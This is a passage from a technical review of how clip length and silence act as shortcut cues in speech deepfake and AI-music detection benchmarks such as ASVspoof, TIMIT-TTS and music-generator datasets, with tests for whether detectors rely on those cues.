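The separation also varied greatly between synthesis systems, and leading silence alone would almost identify the clips from some of them. A histogram that pools all spoofed clips can hide this variation. *ASVspoof 5* reports how well single properties distinguished bona fide clips from those of each of three spoofing systems before the organisers processed the evaluation set. For A21, a text-to-speech system, trailing silence gave an EER of 27.12%, and A21's silences were generally shorter than those of bona fide speech. For A17, another text-to-speech system, the EER was 91.38%, so the difference was reversed, and a rule that treated long trailing silence as a sign of spoofing would have an EER of 8.62%. Pooling the two systems would partly cancel these opposite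 differences.

### The Vicomtech and Granada audit of ASVspoof 5

Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues (2024, *ASASVIcomtech*) audited the ASVspoof 5 data before designing their detectors for the challenge. They plotted clip length and the delay before speech separately for bona fide clips and for each spoofing system.

The training set contains 18,797 bona fide clips and 20,445 spoofed clips from each of eight text-to-speech systems. The bona fide clips are spread roughly evenly between 10 and 20 seconds, while the spoofed clips have a skewed, peaked distribution with a mean near 11 seconds. The bona fide clips come from a collection of audiobook recordings that its creators had cut into segments within that range. A text-to-speech system determines the length of its own output, so the spoofed clips did not have to follow the same distribution.

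The paper gives no AUC for duration, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Across all training clips, the mean length was 11.92 seconds and the standard deviation was 2.99. If bona fide lengths were uniform between 10 and 20 seconds, the spoofed clips would have a mean of about 11.6 seconds and a standard deviation of about 2.8. Treating the spoofed lengths as normally distributed gives an AUC of about 0.8, which would make duration a considerably stronger cue than in the worked example. The real distribution is skewed, so this figure is approximate.

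*Learn from Real* (Zhu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same training set, over 90% of bona fide clips were longer than 10 seconds and most spoofed clips were shorter. If most spoofed clips were under 10 seconds, a mean of 11.6 seconds is hard to reconcile with that unless the distribution has a long upper tail. Both teams agree that longer clips are more likely to be bona fide, but their figures suggest different best cut-offs. A published table of clip counts per length bin would have resolved the discrepancy.

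In the development set, clip lengths in most classes were spread fairly evenly between 3 and 10 seconds. A rule learned in training, such as "clips longer than 14 seconds are bona fide", would therefore label almost every development clip as spoofed. It would be right about 78% of the time, because 109,616 of the 140,950 clips are spoofed, but its balanced accuracy would be about 50%. The sets differ partly because the organisers processed the development and evaluation sets to reduce differences in length, silence and loudness, but left the training set unchanged to encourage entrants to develop methods that avoid shortcuts.

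The audit of speech onset found another cue, the delay before speech begins. Most training clips had no delay. The only clips with one were bona fide or came from A07 or A08, two of the eight text-to-speech systems. A delay thus rules out the other six systems, which produced three quarters of the spoofed clips. If delays were equally common in the three remaining groups, a clip with a delay would have a 31% chance of being bona fide, compared with 10% for the training set as a whole. In the development set, delays were very short and unrelated to the label.

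Martín-Doñas and colleagues designed one detector's input around these findings. The detector always received six seconds of audio, so that it could not use clip length. Those six seconds came from a random position in the clip during training and from the middle during validation and testing, so that the detector could not learn from the delay at the start. This works well for the bona fide training clips, which are all long enough. But a four-second development clip cannot fill the window, and whatever fills the rest may reveal that the clip is short.

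The audit identified possible cues but did not measure whether any detector used them. The team did not report a version of this detector trained on whole clips, which would have shown whether cropping changed its behaviour. The detector's EER on the evaluation set was 28.41%, barely better than the organisers' baseline of 29.12%. The team attributed the poor result to problems during validation and an inability to generalize, and the result is not evidence for or against length being a shortcut.

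Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing whether a detector uses length by comparing different input lengths. Their detector had an EER of 3.03% on the development set when trained on 10-second clips and 6.11% when trained on 15-second clips. They suggested that the cause might be the difference in length between bona fide and spoofed clips, since longer inputs preserve more of it. Their experiment changed both the amount of speech and the amount of padding, so it cannot isolate the effect of length.

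Plotting clip durations without separating them by label can hide a length cue. In *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared durations across the training, development and progress sets (the last is a subset of the evaluation data). The clips were much longer than in earlier challenges, so they extended the input of a baseline detector from 4 to 10 seconds, and its EER on the progress set fell from 16.32% to 12.28%. They attributed the gain to the additional evidence in longer recordings. This is plausible because clips in the progress set averaged only about seven seconds, so a preference for clips over 10 seconds would have helped little there. But the new setting repeats any clip shorter than 10 seconds to fill the input. In the training set, bona fide clips rarely need this and many spoofed clips do, so repetition itself becomes a possible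 cue, a risk that a plot by label would have revealed.

### The length check in TIMIT-TTS

Even a careful audit can compare the wrong groups. In *TIMIT-TTS*, Salvi, Hosler and colleagues (2022) used 12 text-to-speech systems to generate speech for a collection of 430 videos, in which 43 people each read ten short sentences. They checked that track length would not reveal which system had generated a track. Mean length ranged from 2.69 to 3.82 seconds across the systems, with a standard deviation of 0.33 seconds between systems. The researchers concluded that length did not distinguish the systems.

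The means alone are not enough to support that conclusion. All the systems read the same sentences, yet the slowest took 42% longer than the fastest. Whether this difference matters depends on how much the lengths vary within each system, which a histogram or an AUC for each pair of systems would show. Silence varied far more, from an average of 0.05 seconds per track for two of the systems to 0.78 seconds for another. The researchers noticed this because they measured silence separately.

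Comparing the systems with one another works for identifying which system produced a track, but for deepfake detection the designer has to compare synthetic speech with real speech. Salvi and colleagues also produced a version of the dataset in which they stretched or compressed each synthetic track to match the timing of the original recording and restored the original's silence at both ends. These tracks averaged 4.25 seconds, which must also be the average for the real recordings, since each track is as long as its original. The unaltered synthetic tracks averaged 3.10 seconds, so they were on average 27% shorter than the real speech. They also averaged 0.44 seconds of silence, compared with 1.43 seconds in the matched version.

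The researchers then tested a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, and its AUC was 0.20 lower on the matched tracks than on the unaltered ones. They took this as evidence that aligned speech is harder to detect and that detectors need training on it. The AUC may also have fallen because the matched tracks lacked the differences in length and silence, especially since spoofed clips in the detector's training data also had less silence. The alignment changed the sound of the speech too, so the drop in AUC doesn't measure how much each change contributed.

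## Testing whether a trained model uses length

The audit of ASVspoof 5 found that length predicts the label in the training data, but it did not establish whether any detector relied on length. Two tests can help answer this for a particular model. The first trains a separate classifier on clip duration alone, to show what score is possible without using the audio content. The second changes the length of the test clips while keeping their content, and counts how many of the model's decisions change.

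### How the two tests work

The duration-only classifier is a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each example. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The researcher chooses which part to keep, removes the rest from the training and test examples, trains a new model from scratch on what is left, and tests it on the reduced test set. Here the researcher keeps one number per clip, its duration. The same procedure works for the silence at the edges of a clip or the wording of a question.

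The classifier should use the same data splits and metric as the detector, so that the two scores are comparable. It also has to be able to learn more than one cut-off. Logistic regression on a single number can learn only one, so it would miss a generator whose tracks all last exactly 180 seconds if some human songs are shorter and others are longer. A decision tree can learn several cut-offs and would identify those tracks.

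The altered-input test needs an edit that cannot change the correct label. A human recording cut to ten seconds is still a human recording. The researcher runs the model on the original and altered versions of each clip and computes

share of changed decisions = clips whose decision changed / clips tested

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to models that compare two pieces of text, or a text and an image. In one task, the model judges whether a premise supports a hypothesis. The researchers replaced the premise with one from another example chosen at random, which should make the correct answer "neutral", and counted how often the model changed its answer. A model that keeps its answer is probably ignoring the premise. The researchers checked examples from each dataset by hand and found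 that the swap changed the correct answer in 92% to 100% of them.

Counting how many decisions change can miss smaller effects, because a score may move a long way without crossing the threshold. The average change in score and its direction are therefore also worth reporting. If a detector has learned that generated music is short, shortening a track should move its score towards "generated" and lengthening it should move the score towards "human".

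### The length shortcut in AI-music detection

Du and colleagues ran both tests on their benchmark of twelve music generators. In each of twelve rounds, they trained a detector on human music and music from eleven of the generators, then tested it on the twelfth. The tracks from five of the generators are ten-second clips from Comanducci and colleagues' FakeMusicCaps, and are shorter than the benchmark's human tracks.

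The main detector in the comparison was SpecTTTra, a transformer built to process long songs. When its input length is set to 120 seconds, shorter tracks have padding at the end. The duration-only classifier received min(*L*, 120 s), where *L* is the track's original length. This cap roughly matches what the detector could learn about length from padding, since a ten-second clip has 110 seconds of padding, while two-minute and four-minute tracks have none.

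A classifier using only duration had an EER of 0% in all five FakeMusicCaps rounds. Each of these rounds tested a generator that the classifier had not seen in training, but the training data included the other four FakeMusicCaps generators, whose clips were the same length. After the researchers removed the length cue, SpecTTTra's EER averaged 21.2% in these five rounds. The duration-only EER was at most 7.3% in eight of all twelve rounds.

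SpecTTTra's predictions changed in the altered-input test. With 120-second inputs, it labeled 0.5% of unmodified human tracks as generated, but it labeled 100% of the same tracks as generated when the researchers cut them to ten seconds and padded them with zeros.

Their remedy was to give every detector a single five-second window from each track. Every track in the benchmark lasts at least ten seconds, so the window never needs padding. It starts at

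start = ⌊3(*L* − 5 s) / 4⌋

which is about three seconds into a ten-second clip and nearly three minutes into a four-minute track. The starting point still depends on length, so a detector could in principle learn that the early part of a piece sounds different from the later part. That is a much weaker cue than 110 seconds of zeros.

With the commercial generator Suno held out, SpecTTTra's EER improved from 38.1% with 120-second inputs to 30.5% with five-second inputs, even though the detector was designed for long songs. One plausible reason is that the long-input version had learned to associate generated music with short clips, which would not help with a generator that can produce full-length songs. The result shows that shorter inputs need not make detection worse, but it is only weak evidence for that explanation, because the change of input also altered what the model could learn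 about the music itself, and Suno is one generator out of twelve.

Removing length does not remove every difference between the sources. Du and colleagues' own detector, IncrementDET, has a small linear classifier for each generator, trained to separate that generator's tracks from human ones. Such a classifier might recognise where the files came from instead of how the music was made. To check this, the researchers trained a classifier to separate each human source from the other human sources, as if it were a generator. None of these tracks are synthetic, so any success has to come from other differences, such as musical style or file encoding.

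| Tracks the classifier had to recognise | EER |
|---|---|
| Jamendo | 41.4% |
| ccMixter | 37.6% |
| FMA | 36.0% |
| Internet Archive netlabels | 30.8% |
| Pixabay | 24.8% |
| MagnaTagATune | 0.15% |
| Twelve generators, each separately | 0.6% on average, 4.1% at most |

Five of the six human sources were hard to recognise, so ordinary differences between music platforms probably do not explain the generator results. The sixth, MagnaTagATune, had a lower EER than the average generator, and the researchers attribute its near-perfect separation to low-bitrate MP3 encoding. The check cannot rule out that the results are explained by a property that the five FakeMusicCaps generators share and no human source has.

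### Separating length from padding

Cutting a track to ten seconds and filling the rest of the window with zeros shortens the track, but it also adds a long stretch of digital silence, creates an abrupt ending and removes most of the music. The missing music might have contained evidence of human authorship, such as the way a piece develops over two minutes.

Elazar and colleagues also caution that when a test deletes part of an input, a model may respond strangely simply because it never encountered anything similar in training. This objection applies to Rubio and colleagues' test with four seconds of added zeros. It applies less to SpecTTTra, whose training data included many ten-second clips followed by padding. All of those clips were generated, so the model first encountered human music in that format during the test.

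When zeros fill the rest of a fixed 120-second window, the amount of padding is always 120 seconds minus the length of the track, so no experiment can vary one and hold the other constant. But by making two more versions of each human track, a researcher can find out whether the detector responds to the amount of padding, the presence of any padding, or the shortage of music.

| Version of the track | Music in the window | Zeros in the window |
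|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, at least 120 s long | 120 s | None |
| Cut and padded | 10 s | 110 s |
| Slightly cut and padded | 110 s | 10 s |
| Cut and looped | 10 s, played twelve times | None |

Du and colleagues report only the unmodified and the cut-and-padded versions. If the detector also labeled the slightly cut tracks as generated, any padding or an abrupt ending would be enough to trigger that label. If it labeled the looped tracks as human, ten seconds of music would be enough for the correct answer, and the padding would have caused the errors. A "generated" label on the looped tracks would be harder to interpret, because the repetition might cause it.

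A researcher could also loop the generated ten-second clips until they fill the window. A detector that relies on length should then start to label them as human. This reverse test is useful because a detector that labels any damaged-looking input as generated would appear to rely on length in the first test but not in this one.

The benchmark's human music already provides a partial control. FMA's large subset and MagnaTagATune, which together supply 607 of the 2,000 human test tracks, consist of excerpts about 30 seconds long that would need about 90 seconds of padding. If the researchers used this test set, an error rate of 0.5% on unmodified tracks means SpecTTTra mislabeled only about ten of them, so it must have classified nearly all the padded excerpts as human. Padding and abrupt endings would then not be enough to trigger the "generated" label. The detector would be responding to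 something specific to the ten-second versions, either their length or how little music they contain.

### What a cue-only classifier cannot show

A duration-only classifier with a low EER shows that length is enough to do well on a test set, but not that a detector uses length, because the classifier and the detector are different models. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) found a case where part of the input was enough to do well, but models given the full input also used the rest. They used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). A model given only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, and a model given both sentences was right 91% of the time.

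The researchers then selected examples that a simple model could solve from the hypothesis alone or from short word sequences, and rewrote the premises so that the correct answer changed. A model relying only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. The model that saw both sentences gave the new correct answer 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time for changes from neutral to entailment. It therefore used the premise in most cases, despite the strong shortcut in its training data, whereas SpecTTTra responded in the opposite way when tracks were shortened.

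Elazar and colleagues tested ten datasets and concluded that how much a model relies on part of the input depends mainly on the data. They also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, relied less on the full input as they added worked examples to its prompt, even though its accuracy rose. A higher test score therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

Poor performance by a duration-only classifier doesn't prove that a dataset is free of surface cues, either. Feng and colleagues made this argument with two artificial versions of SNLI. In one, they copied every example three times, once for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this version, because each hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, but a model that sees the premise can read the label there.

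A premise-only model would expose that trick, so the second version split the answer between a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. When the premise contained code word A, for example, the label was entailment if the hypothesis contained B, neutral if it contained D and contradiction if it contained F. Neither code word reveals the label without the other, so a model that sees only one sentence fails, while a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either.

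Length can be part of a similar combination. Suppose a music benchmark draws equally on two platforms. On one, generated tracks last 10 seconds and human tracks last 30 seconds, and on the other the lengths are reversed. A duration-only classifier would have an EER of 50%, and a table of labels by duration would look balanced. But a detector that recognised each track's platform from its file compression could still use length to label every track correctly. Running the duration-only classifier separately for each platform would reveal the problem.

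Feng and colleagues found a combination of this kind in the original SNLI as well. Their hypothesis-only model had an accuracy of 70.10%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised it to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples it had previously failed. For instance, it learned to treat "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction when the added noun was "camera", since children near a camera tend to be smiling in the training captions.

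Filtering a dataset with weak baselines raises the same difficulty. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of how a described situation continues, uses wrong answers chosen to defeat a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger language model given the full text, then solved it easily.

To find out what a detector could have learned about length, the researcher has to train the duration-only classifier on the detector's own training set. *Explainable Detection of Machine Generated Music and Early Systematic Evaluation* uses part of a second dataset, M6, to test detectors on unfamiliar material. The two classes in that part average 29.99 and 58.06 seconds, so a duration-only classifier trained on it would probably do well. But a detector trained only on FakeMusicCaps, where every clip lasts ten seconds, had no chance to learn a rule about length.

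### Whether audio language models perceive length

An audio language model accepts sound and answers in words, so a researcher can ask it how long a clip lasts. Two benchmarks include this question, and most of the models tested on them answered it poorly.

*SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on twelve basic properties of sound, including duration, with 200 questions for each property. Half of the duration questions ask whether a single sound lasts longer than 2.4 seconds, and the other half ask which of two sounds is longer. Chance is 50%. Three human listeners answered a sample of the questions and were right 92% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 77%, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 68%, and GPT-4o Audio scored 49%. Most of the others were also close to chance.

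The researchers padded every sound with zeros to four seconds, so the length of the file does not reveal the answer. This isolates the ability to judge a sound's duration, but it makes some questions ambiguous. One version asks whether the "audio clip" is longer than 2.4 seconds, which is always true of the padded file. A model that correctly measured the whole file would answer "longer" every time and score about 50% on a balanced set. Some low scores may therefore reflect a different reading of the question.

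*BLAB* (Ahia, Bartelds and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the total length of 200 recordings, which lasted from 8 seconds to 92 minutes and averaged 27 minutes. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the exact number of seconds for 0.5% of them and Gemini 2.0 Pro for none. When answers within two seconds counted as correct, they were right for 3.5% and 2.5%, respectively. They often overestimated, and most of their correct answers were for recordings shorter than a minute.

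This test is very strict. Two seconds is about 0.1% of a 27-minute recording, so a model that was off by 1% would fail. A detector can exploit length with far less precision. In the music benchmark, it was enough to tell ten seconds from two minutes.

Ahia and colleagues tested six models on estimating the length of clips of up to 30 seconds, and the models were within two seconds on 20.5% to 34.5% of them. The models may have achieved even these scores with little listening. The short version of the benchmark contains 346 minutes of audio for 813 questions, so its clips must average at least 25.5 seconds. If the clips in the duration task are typical, many of them last nearly 30 seconds, and a program that always answered "28" might do as well as the models. Testing such a program would show how much of the models' scores reflects perception. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, and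 newer ones may do much better.

A model that cannot state a clip's length may still encode it. Most audio language models have an encoder, which turns sound into vectors, and a language model, which produces the answer from those vectors. Sun and colleagues froze the encoders of several models and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors to answer the same question: whether a single sound lasted longer than 2.4 seconds.

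| Model | Probe on the encoder | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 100% | 50% |
| Kimi-Audio | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98% | 60% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 94% | 54% |
| MiDashengLM | 94% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 94% | 80% |

Qwen2-Audio's encoder contained enough information to answer every test question, yet the full model did no better than guessing. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in connecting the encoder to the language model and turning its vectors into an answer. However, the comparison favours the probe, which trained on half of the questions and could learn where the boundary lay. The full model had to recognise a length of 2.4 seconds without any examples. The high probe scores show that the vectors encode duration, but not exactly why the full model fails to report it.

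When the task was to compare two sounds, the probes scored only 50% to 62%. The probe averages the vectors over time, which makes it hard to tell which sound came first. Qwen3-Omni scored 73% on these comparisons, although the probe on its encoder scored 50%. The model receives the sound only through that encoder, so the vectors must have contained information that the probe missed. A low probe score therefore does not show that an encoder has lost the information, and Feng and colleagues' warning about weak baselines applies to weak probes too.

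Much like the probe, a model trained on a labeled benchmark learns from the examples which feature of the vectors separates the labels. It can use a feature that tracks length without having to give the length in seconds, so asking an audio language model how long a clip lasts is a poor way to find out whether length affects its other answers.

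## Silence in speech deepfake detection

The best-documented shortcut in speech deepfake detection is the silence at the start or end of a clip. Most of the evidence comes from ASVspoof 2019, which has two tasks. In the physical access task, an attacker carries out a replay attack by playing a recording of the target speaker into the microphone of a voice-authentication system. In the logical access task, the attacker feeds synthetic or converted speech directly into the system. Silence predicts the label in both tasks, but in opposite directions.

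### Trailing silence in replayed speech

Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, found the problem while preparing their challenge entry. They trained the same convolutional network twice on the replay task, once on the first four seconds of each recording and once on the last four. On the development set, the EER was 10.77% for the first four seconds and 5.98% for the last four. Among the recordings that the second network classified confidently, the spoofed ones tended to end with longer runs of zero-valued samples. The silence at the start did not differ in this way.

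To test whether detectors used these zeros, the researchers deleted them from the test recordings, the training recordings or both. They did this for the network and for two Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) with different frequency features.

| EER on the development set | Zeros kept | Deleted in testing only | Deleted in training only | Deleted in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, last four seconds | 5.98% | 19.80% | 11.20% | 12.85% |
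| First GMM | 9.18% | 13.27% | 54.76% | 41.09% |
| Second GMM | 10.06% | 15.59% | 57.98% | 58.71% |

Removing the zeros from only the test recordings more than tripled the network's EER, so the network had relied on them. Retraining without the zeros reversed about half of that increase. The retrained network's EER of 12.85% is therefore a better estimate of how well the network detects replay than the original 5.98%.

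The GMM results are harder to explain. The two GMMs trained on unaltered recordings did only four to six points worse when the zeros were removed from the test recordings, so they must have learned useful cues from the speech. Yet the GMMs trained without the zeros did little better than chance, or worse, on the same test recordings. Chettri and colleagues suggest that spoofed and bona fide speech frames are too similar for these models to separate, but that doesn't explain why the first two GMMs could separate them.

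The last-four-seconds network, which was built around the shortcut, had an EER of 5.75% on the challenge's evaluation set. The team's nine-model ensemble had 6.11%, so choosing a detector by EER would have favored the shortcut network. However, a bug had made one of the ensemble's nine models give random answers.

### Leading silence in synthetic speech

In the logical access task, bona fide clips have longer silences than text-to-speech clips. In 2021, Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network on only the duration of each clip's leading silence. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.12% on the evaluation set and 31.09% on the development set, where fewer of the attacks have unusually short silence. The same approach had an EER of 19.93% on the logical access task of ASVspoof 2021 and 17.42% on its new deepfake task.

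The researchers then trained three ordinary detectors under four conditions. They trimmed the silence from both ends of each clip, took a random 2.4-second excerpt (which only sometimes includes the start or end), did both, or did neither.

| EER on the evaluation set | Residual network | Convolutional and recurrent network | LSTM (recurrent network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip, silence kept | 5.87% | 7.48% | 8.33% |
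| Random excerpt, silence kept | 24.68% | 20.02% | 19.05% |
| Whole clip, silence trimmed | 27.23% | 26.27% | 27.28% |
| Random excerpt, silence trimmed | 29.13% | 25.47% | 25.62% |

Only the first condition gives a detector the full silence every time. The second leaves silence in the data but makes its duration unreliable, while the third removes only the silence. The fourth uses excerpts of the trimmed clips. Its EER differs from that of the whole trimmed clips by less than two points, so shorter excerpts are not a large problem in themselves. The much larger rise in the second row therefore comes mainly from losing reliable access to the silence. In every condition but the first, all three detectors did worse than the network that received only the duration of the leading silence.

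The development set would not have revealed the problem. Trimming whole clips in that set raised the EER of the convolutional and recurrent network only from 0.15% to 0.68%. The development set contains the same six attacks as the training set, whereas 11 of the 13 attacks in the evaluation set are new. The network could detect the attacks it was trained on from the speech itself, and it relied on silence mainly to detect new ones.

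Two more experiments produced the study's best-known figures. The researchers trained an LSTM on unaltered audio and trimmed silence only from the evaluation clips, which raised its EER from 7.35% to 35.32%. They also trained RawNet2, a network that works directly on the waveform, and its EER rose from 3.61% with silence to 15.50% when it was trained on trimmed clips. The LSTM result reflects reliance on silence, but also any difficulty caused by the mismatch between training and test audio. The RawNet2 result comes closer to measuring what a detector can learn without silence, though Elabid and Arar note that Müller and colleagues do not make clear whether they also trimmed the test clips.

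Trimming silence removes both its duration and its content, such as breaths and microphone noise, so these experiments cannot show which of the two the detectors used.

### Duration and content by type of attack

Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the duration of silence separately from its content. They first measured the share of each clip that a voice activity detector marked as silence, including pauses between words. In the logical access data, this share averaged about 40% for bona fide speech. Used alone as a detection score, it gave EERs of 0.20% to 7.89% on the ten text-to-speech attacks in the evaluation set. On the three voice conversion attacks, which keep the pauses from human speech, the EERs were 46% to 47%.

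How well the share of silence identifies fake speech depends on the dataset as well as the generator. Two of the attacks use Tacotron 2, a neural text-to-speech model, and the share of silence identified them almost perfectly. But in another dataset, FAD, speech from a Tacotron 2 system had about as much silence as bona fide speech.

Voice conversion can still leave traces in the faint sounds within silences. Some systems reproduce background noise and breathing but not the small sounds of lips meeting. Others convert only the frames that contain speech, which leaves the silence nearly identical to the original.

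The researchers tested three detectors on several versions of the audio. SENet and LCNN are convolutional networks that use frequency features, and AASIST works on the waveform. Replacing silence with zeros removes its content but keeps its position and duration. Masking the speech leaves only the silence. Cutting out the silence and joining the remaining speech removes both its content and its duration.

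| EER on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered audio | 1.14% | 6.76% | 1.59% |
| Silence replaced with zeros | 3.44% | 4.66% | 2.50% |
| Speech masked, silence kept | 6.24% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Silence cut from training and test audio | 20.1% | 26.4% | 21.0% |
| Silence cut from test audio only | 25.5% | 28.7% | 23.8% |

Removing only the content of the silences had a small effect and even helped LCNN, while cutting the silences out entirely raised every EER to at least 20%. Across the whole set, the duration and position of the silences therefore mattered far more than their content. SENet could detect most attacks without any speech. However, cutting out pauses also creates abrupt joins between words, which may account for part of the difference.

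The pattern was different for voice conversion. For A18, one of these attacks, classifying clips by their share of silence gave an EER of 46.3%, but SENet reached 6.22% with the speech masked. SENet must have used something other than the total amount of silence, most likely the content of the silent segments.

The content of silence can also be a misleading cue. When the researchers trained SENet on ASVspoof 2019 and tested it on the ASVspoof 2015 evaluation data, replacing silence with zeros lowered its EER from 45.09% to 13.15%. SENet had apparently learned details from the unaltered silence in the 2019 recordings that did not apply to the older ones.

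### The hidden subset in ASVspoof 2021

Without telling entrants, the organisers of the next challenge tested whether the submitted detectors depended on silence. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes hidden subsets of clips from which a voice activity detector had removed the non-speech, including pauses. Entrants scored these clips along with all the others, and the results did not affect the rankings.

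The ten best systems in the logical access task did substantially worse on the hidden subset than on ordinary evaluation clips. Their performance dropped more on text-to-speech than on voice conversion, which fits the difference in silence between the two. Results were similar in the deepfake task, which uses compressed speech of the kind found online.

For the replay task, the organisers had already shortened any leading or trailing non-speech longer than 0.3 seconds, and replaying a recording should not change the length of its pauses. The ten best replay systems still did notably worse without non-speech, which suggests that they used the sound in the non-speech segments, such as room noise.

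The deepfake task also showed how a silence cue can fail on new recordings. Of the 33 systems, 23 had EERs below 10% on the progress set, which entrants used for interim checks, but every system had an EER above 15% on the evaluation set. The progress set contained only ASVspoof 2019 material, while the evaluation set added recordings from the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020. The winning system had an EER of 0.55% when all the bona fide clips came from ASVspoof 2019, 23.39% when they came from the 2018 challenge, and 16.98% for the 2020 challenge. The spoofed clips were the same each time, so the new bona fide speech caused the difficulty.

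Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on uncompressed clips, using only the share of non-speech in each clip as the score. The equal error rate was 10.36% with ASVspoof 2019 bona fide clips, 44.17% with those from 2018 and 51.14% with those from 2020. The systems had probably learned, at least in part, to recognise bona fide speech by the amount of silence in the 2019 recordings. The new recordings also came from other speakers and microphones, so silence may not account for the whole drop in performance.

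### Whether silence is a fair cue

Liu and colleagues call the length of silence "a database characteristic that should not serve as a cue", but accept that its content can be legitimate evidence, because background sound is a natural part of recorded speech. Müller and colleagues take a similar position. They expect that text-to-speech systems cannot fake silence perfectly, and object only to datasets in which the duration of silence differs between the labels.

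The objection is that an attacker controls the file and can add or remove silence. Zhang and colleagues tested this on detectors trained on unaltered audio. They added silence or noise to both ends of the spoofed clips and left the bona fide clips unchanged.

| Added to the spoofed clips | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.14% | 6.76% | 1.59% |
| Silence from bona fide clips | 23.05% | 25.37% | 15.88% |
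| White noise | 2.90% | 9.30% | 12.59% |
| Silence from spoofed clips | 2.65% | 5.14% | 10.13% |

AASIST did much worse whatever the researchers added, which suggests that it relied on the amount of silence. White noise hardly affected SENet, but silence from genuine recordings raised its equal error rate (EER) to 23.05%, so SENet must have responded to the content of the silence. An attacker with a few genuine recordings can therefore imitate both the amount and the content of genuine silence. The test may exaggerate how easy this is, because the genuine silence came from the detectors' own training clips.

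Text-to-speech clips contain little silence for an attacker to remove, but many speech systems automatically cut silence before further processing, which makes genuine clips resemble spoofed ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed silence from the test clips, the version of AASIST trained on unaltered audio rejected more genuine speech. A detector that relies on silence could therefore reject real customers as well as admit attackers.

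The content of silence is reasonable evidence for an examiner who has an untouched recording. In voice authentication, the attacker supplies the audio, so neither the length nor the content of silence is safe evidence. A benchmark for that setting should test detectors on spoofed clips with added genuine silence and on clips without silence. The hidden subset in ASVspoof 2021 covered only clips without silence.

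### Trimming in training, testing or both

Elabid and Arar's November 2026 study of WavLM gives the most detailed account of what trimming does. They kept the speech model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers, pooled in two ways, for a total of 24 configurations. They tested each configuration with all four combinations of trimmed and untrimmed training and test audio, as Chettri and colleagues had done for replay detection. Elabid and Arar credit Shim and colleagues with reporting results for the same four combinations in 2024 for a complete detector, a version of AASIST.

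In the untrimmed evaluation set, the median leading silence was 0.77 seconds for bona fide clips and 0.05 seconds for spoofed ones.

| EER on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set | Tested on untrimmed audio | Tested on trimmed audio |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on untrimmed audio | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trained on trimmed audio | 5.37% | 5.99% |

The classifier trained with silence (top row) depended on it. Trimming only the test audio raised its EER by 6.3 points, the smallest rise among the 24 configurations. The largest was 19.9 points, at layer 1. The classifier trained without silence (bottom row) gave nearly the same result on trimmed and untrimmed test audio, so it had not learned to depend on silence.

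Mismatched training accounts for only 1.8 of the 6.3 points lost, the amount recovered by retraining on trimmed audio (right-hand column). The other 4.5 points remained lost when training and test audio matched, because the classifier did not learn an equally good cue from the speech.

Researchers often rank the layers of a speech model to find out where it stores evidence of spoofing, and silence can distort this ranking. Elabid and Arar ranked the layers once with untrimmed training and test audio and once with both trimmed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.58, so about 14 of the 66 pairs among the 12 layers changed order. Layer 5 remained the best. With the pooling used in the table above, layer 1 fell from sixth place to last and layer 2 from fifth to tenth, because silence had made the early layers look more useful for detecting synthetic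 speech than they were.

The results also depend on how aggressively researchers trim. The main experiments used a 40 dB threshold, which trims each end of a clip back to the nearest frame with at least one ten-thousandth of the loudest frame's energy. A 20 dB threshold raises that minimum to one hundredth and removes more audio.

| Threshold | Median removed from bona fide clips | Median removed from spoofed clips | Rise in EER when only test audio is trimmed, layers 3 to 5 |
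|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1.17 s | 0.29 s | 6.3 to 10.2 points |
| 20 dB | 1.56 s | 0.45 s | 10.6 to 18.0 points |
| 15 dB | 1.64 s | 0.51 s | 11.2 to 19.1 points |

Trimming at the 40 dB threshold leaves some of the cue behind. A classifier that used only measurements of silence had an EER of 19% to 23% on untrimmed audio, depending on how the researchers defined silence. On trimmed audio its EER was 33% to 36%, which is still better than chance. Sometimes a faint click before the speech is loud enough to stop the trimming, so the pause after the click remains.

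Stricter thresholds may remove breaths and weak speech sounds along with the silence. At 15 dB, trimming removed a median of 54% of each bona fide clip, and the best layer changed from 5 to 6. The larger rises at strict thresholds could therefore reflect the loss of speech as well as silence. Trimming settings also affected the results of Zhang and colleagues. When their voice activity detector used frames of 30 milliseconds instead of 10, it left more silence in the audio, and the EER of the retrained SENet fell from 20.11% to 8.73%.

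No threshold cleanly separates silence from speech, so results at a single threshold are weak evidence of whether trimming has removed the cue. Retraining the silence-only classifier after trimming is a useful check. If its EER is well below 50%, a detector can still use the remaining silence.

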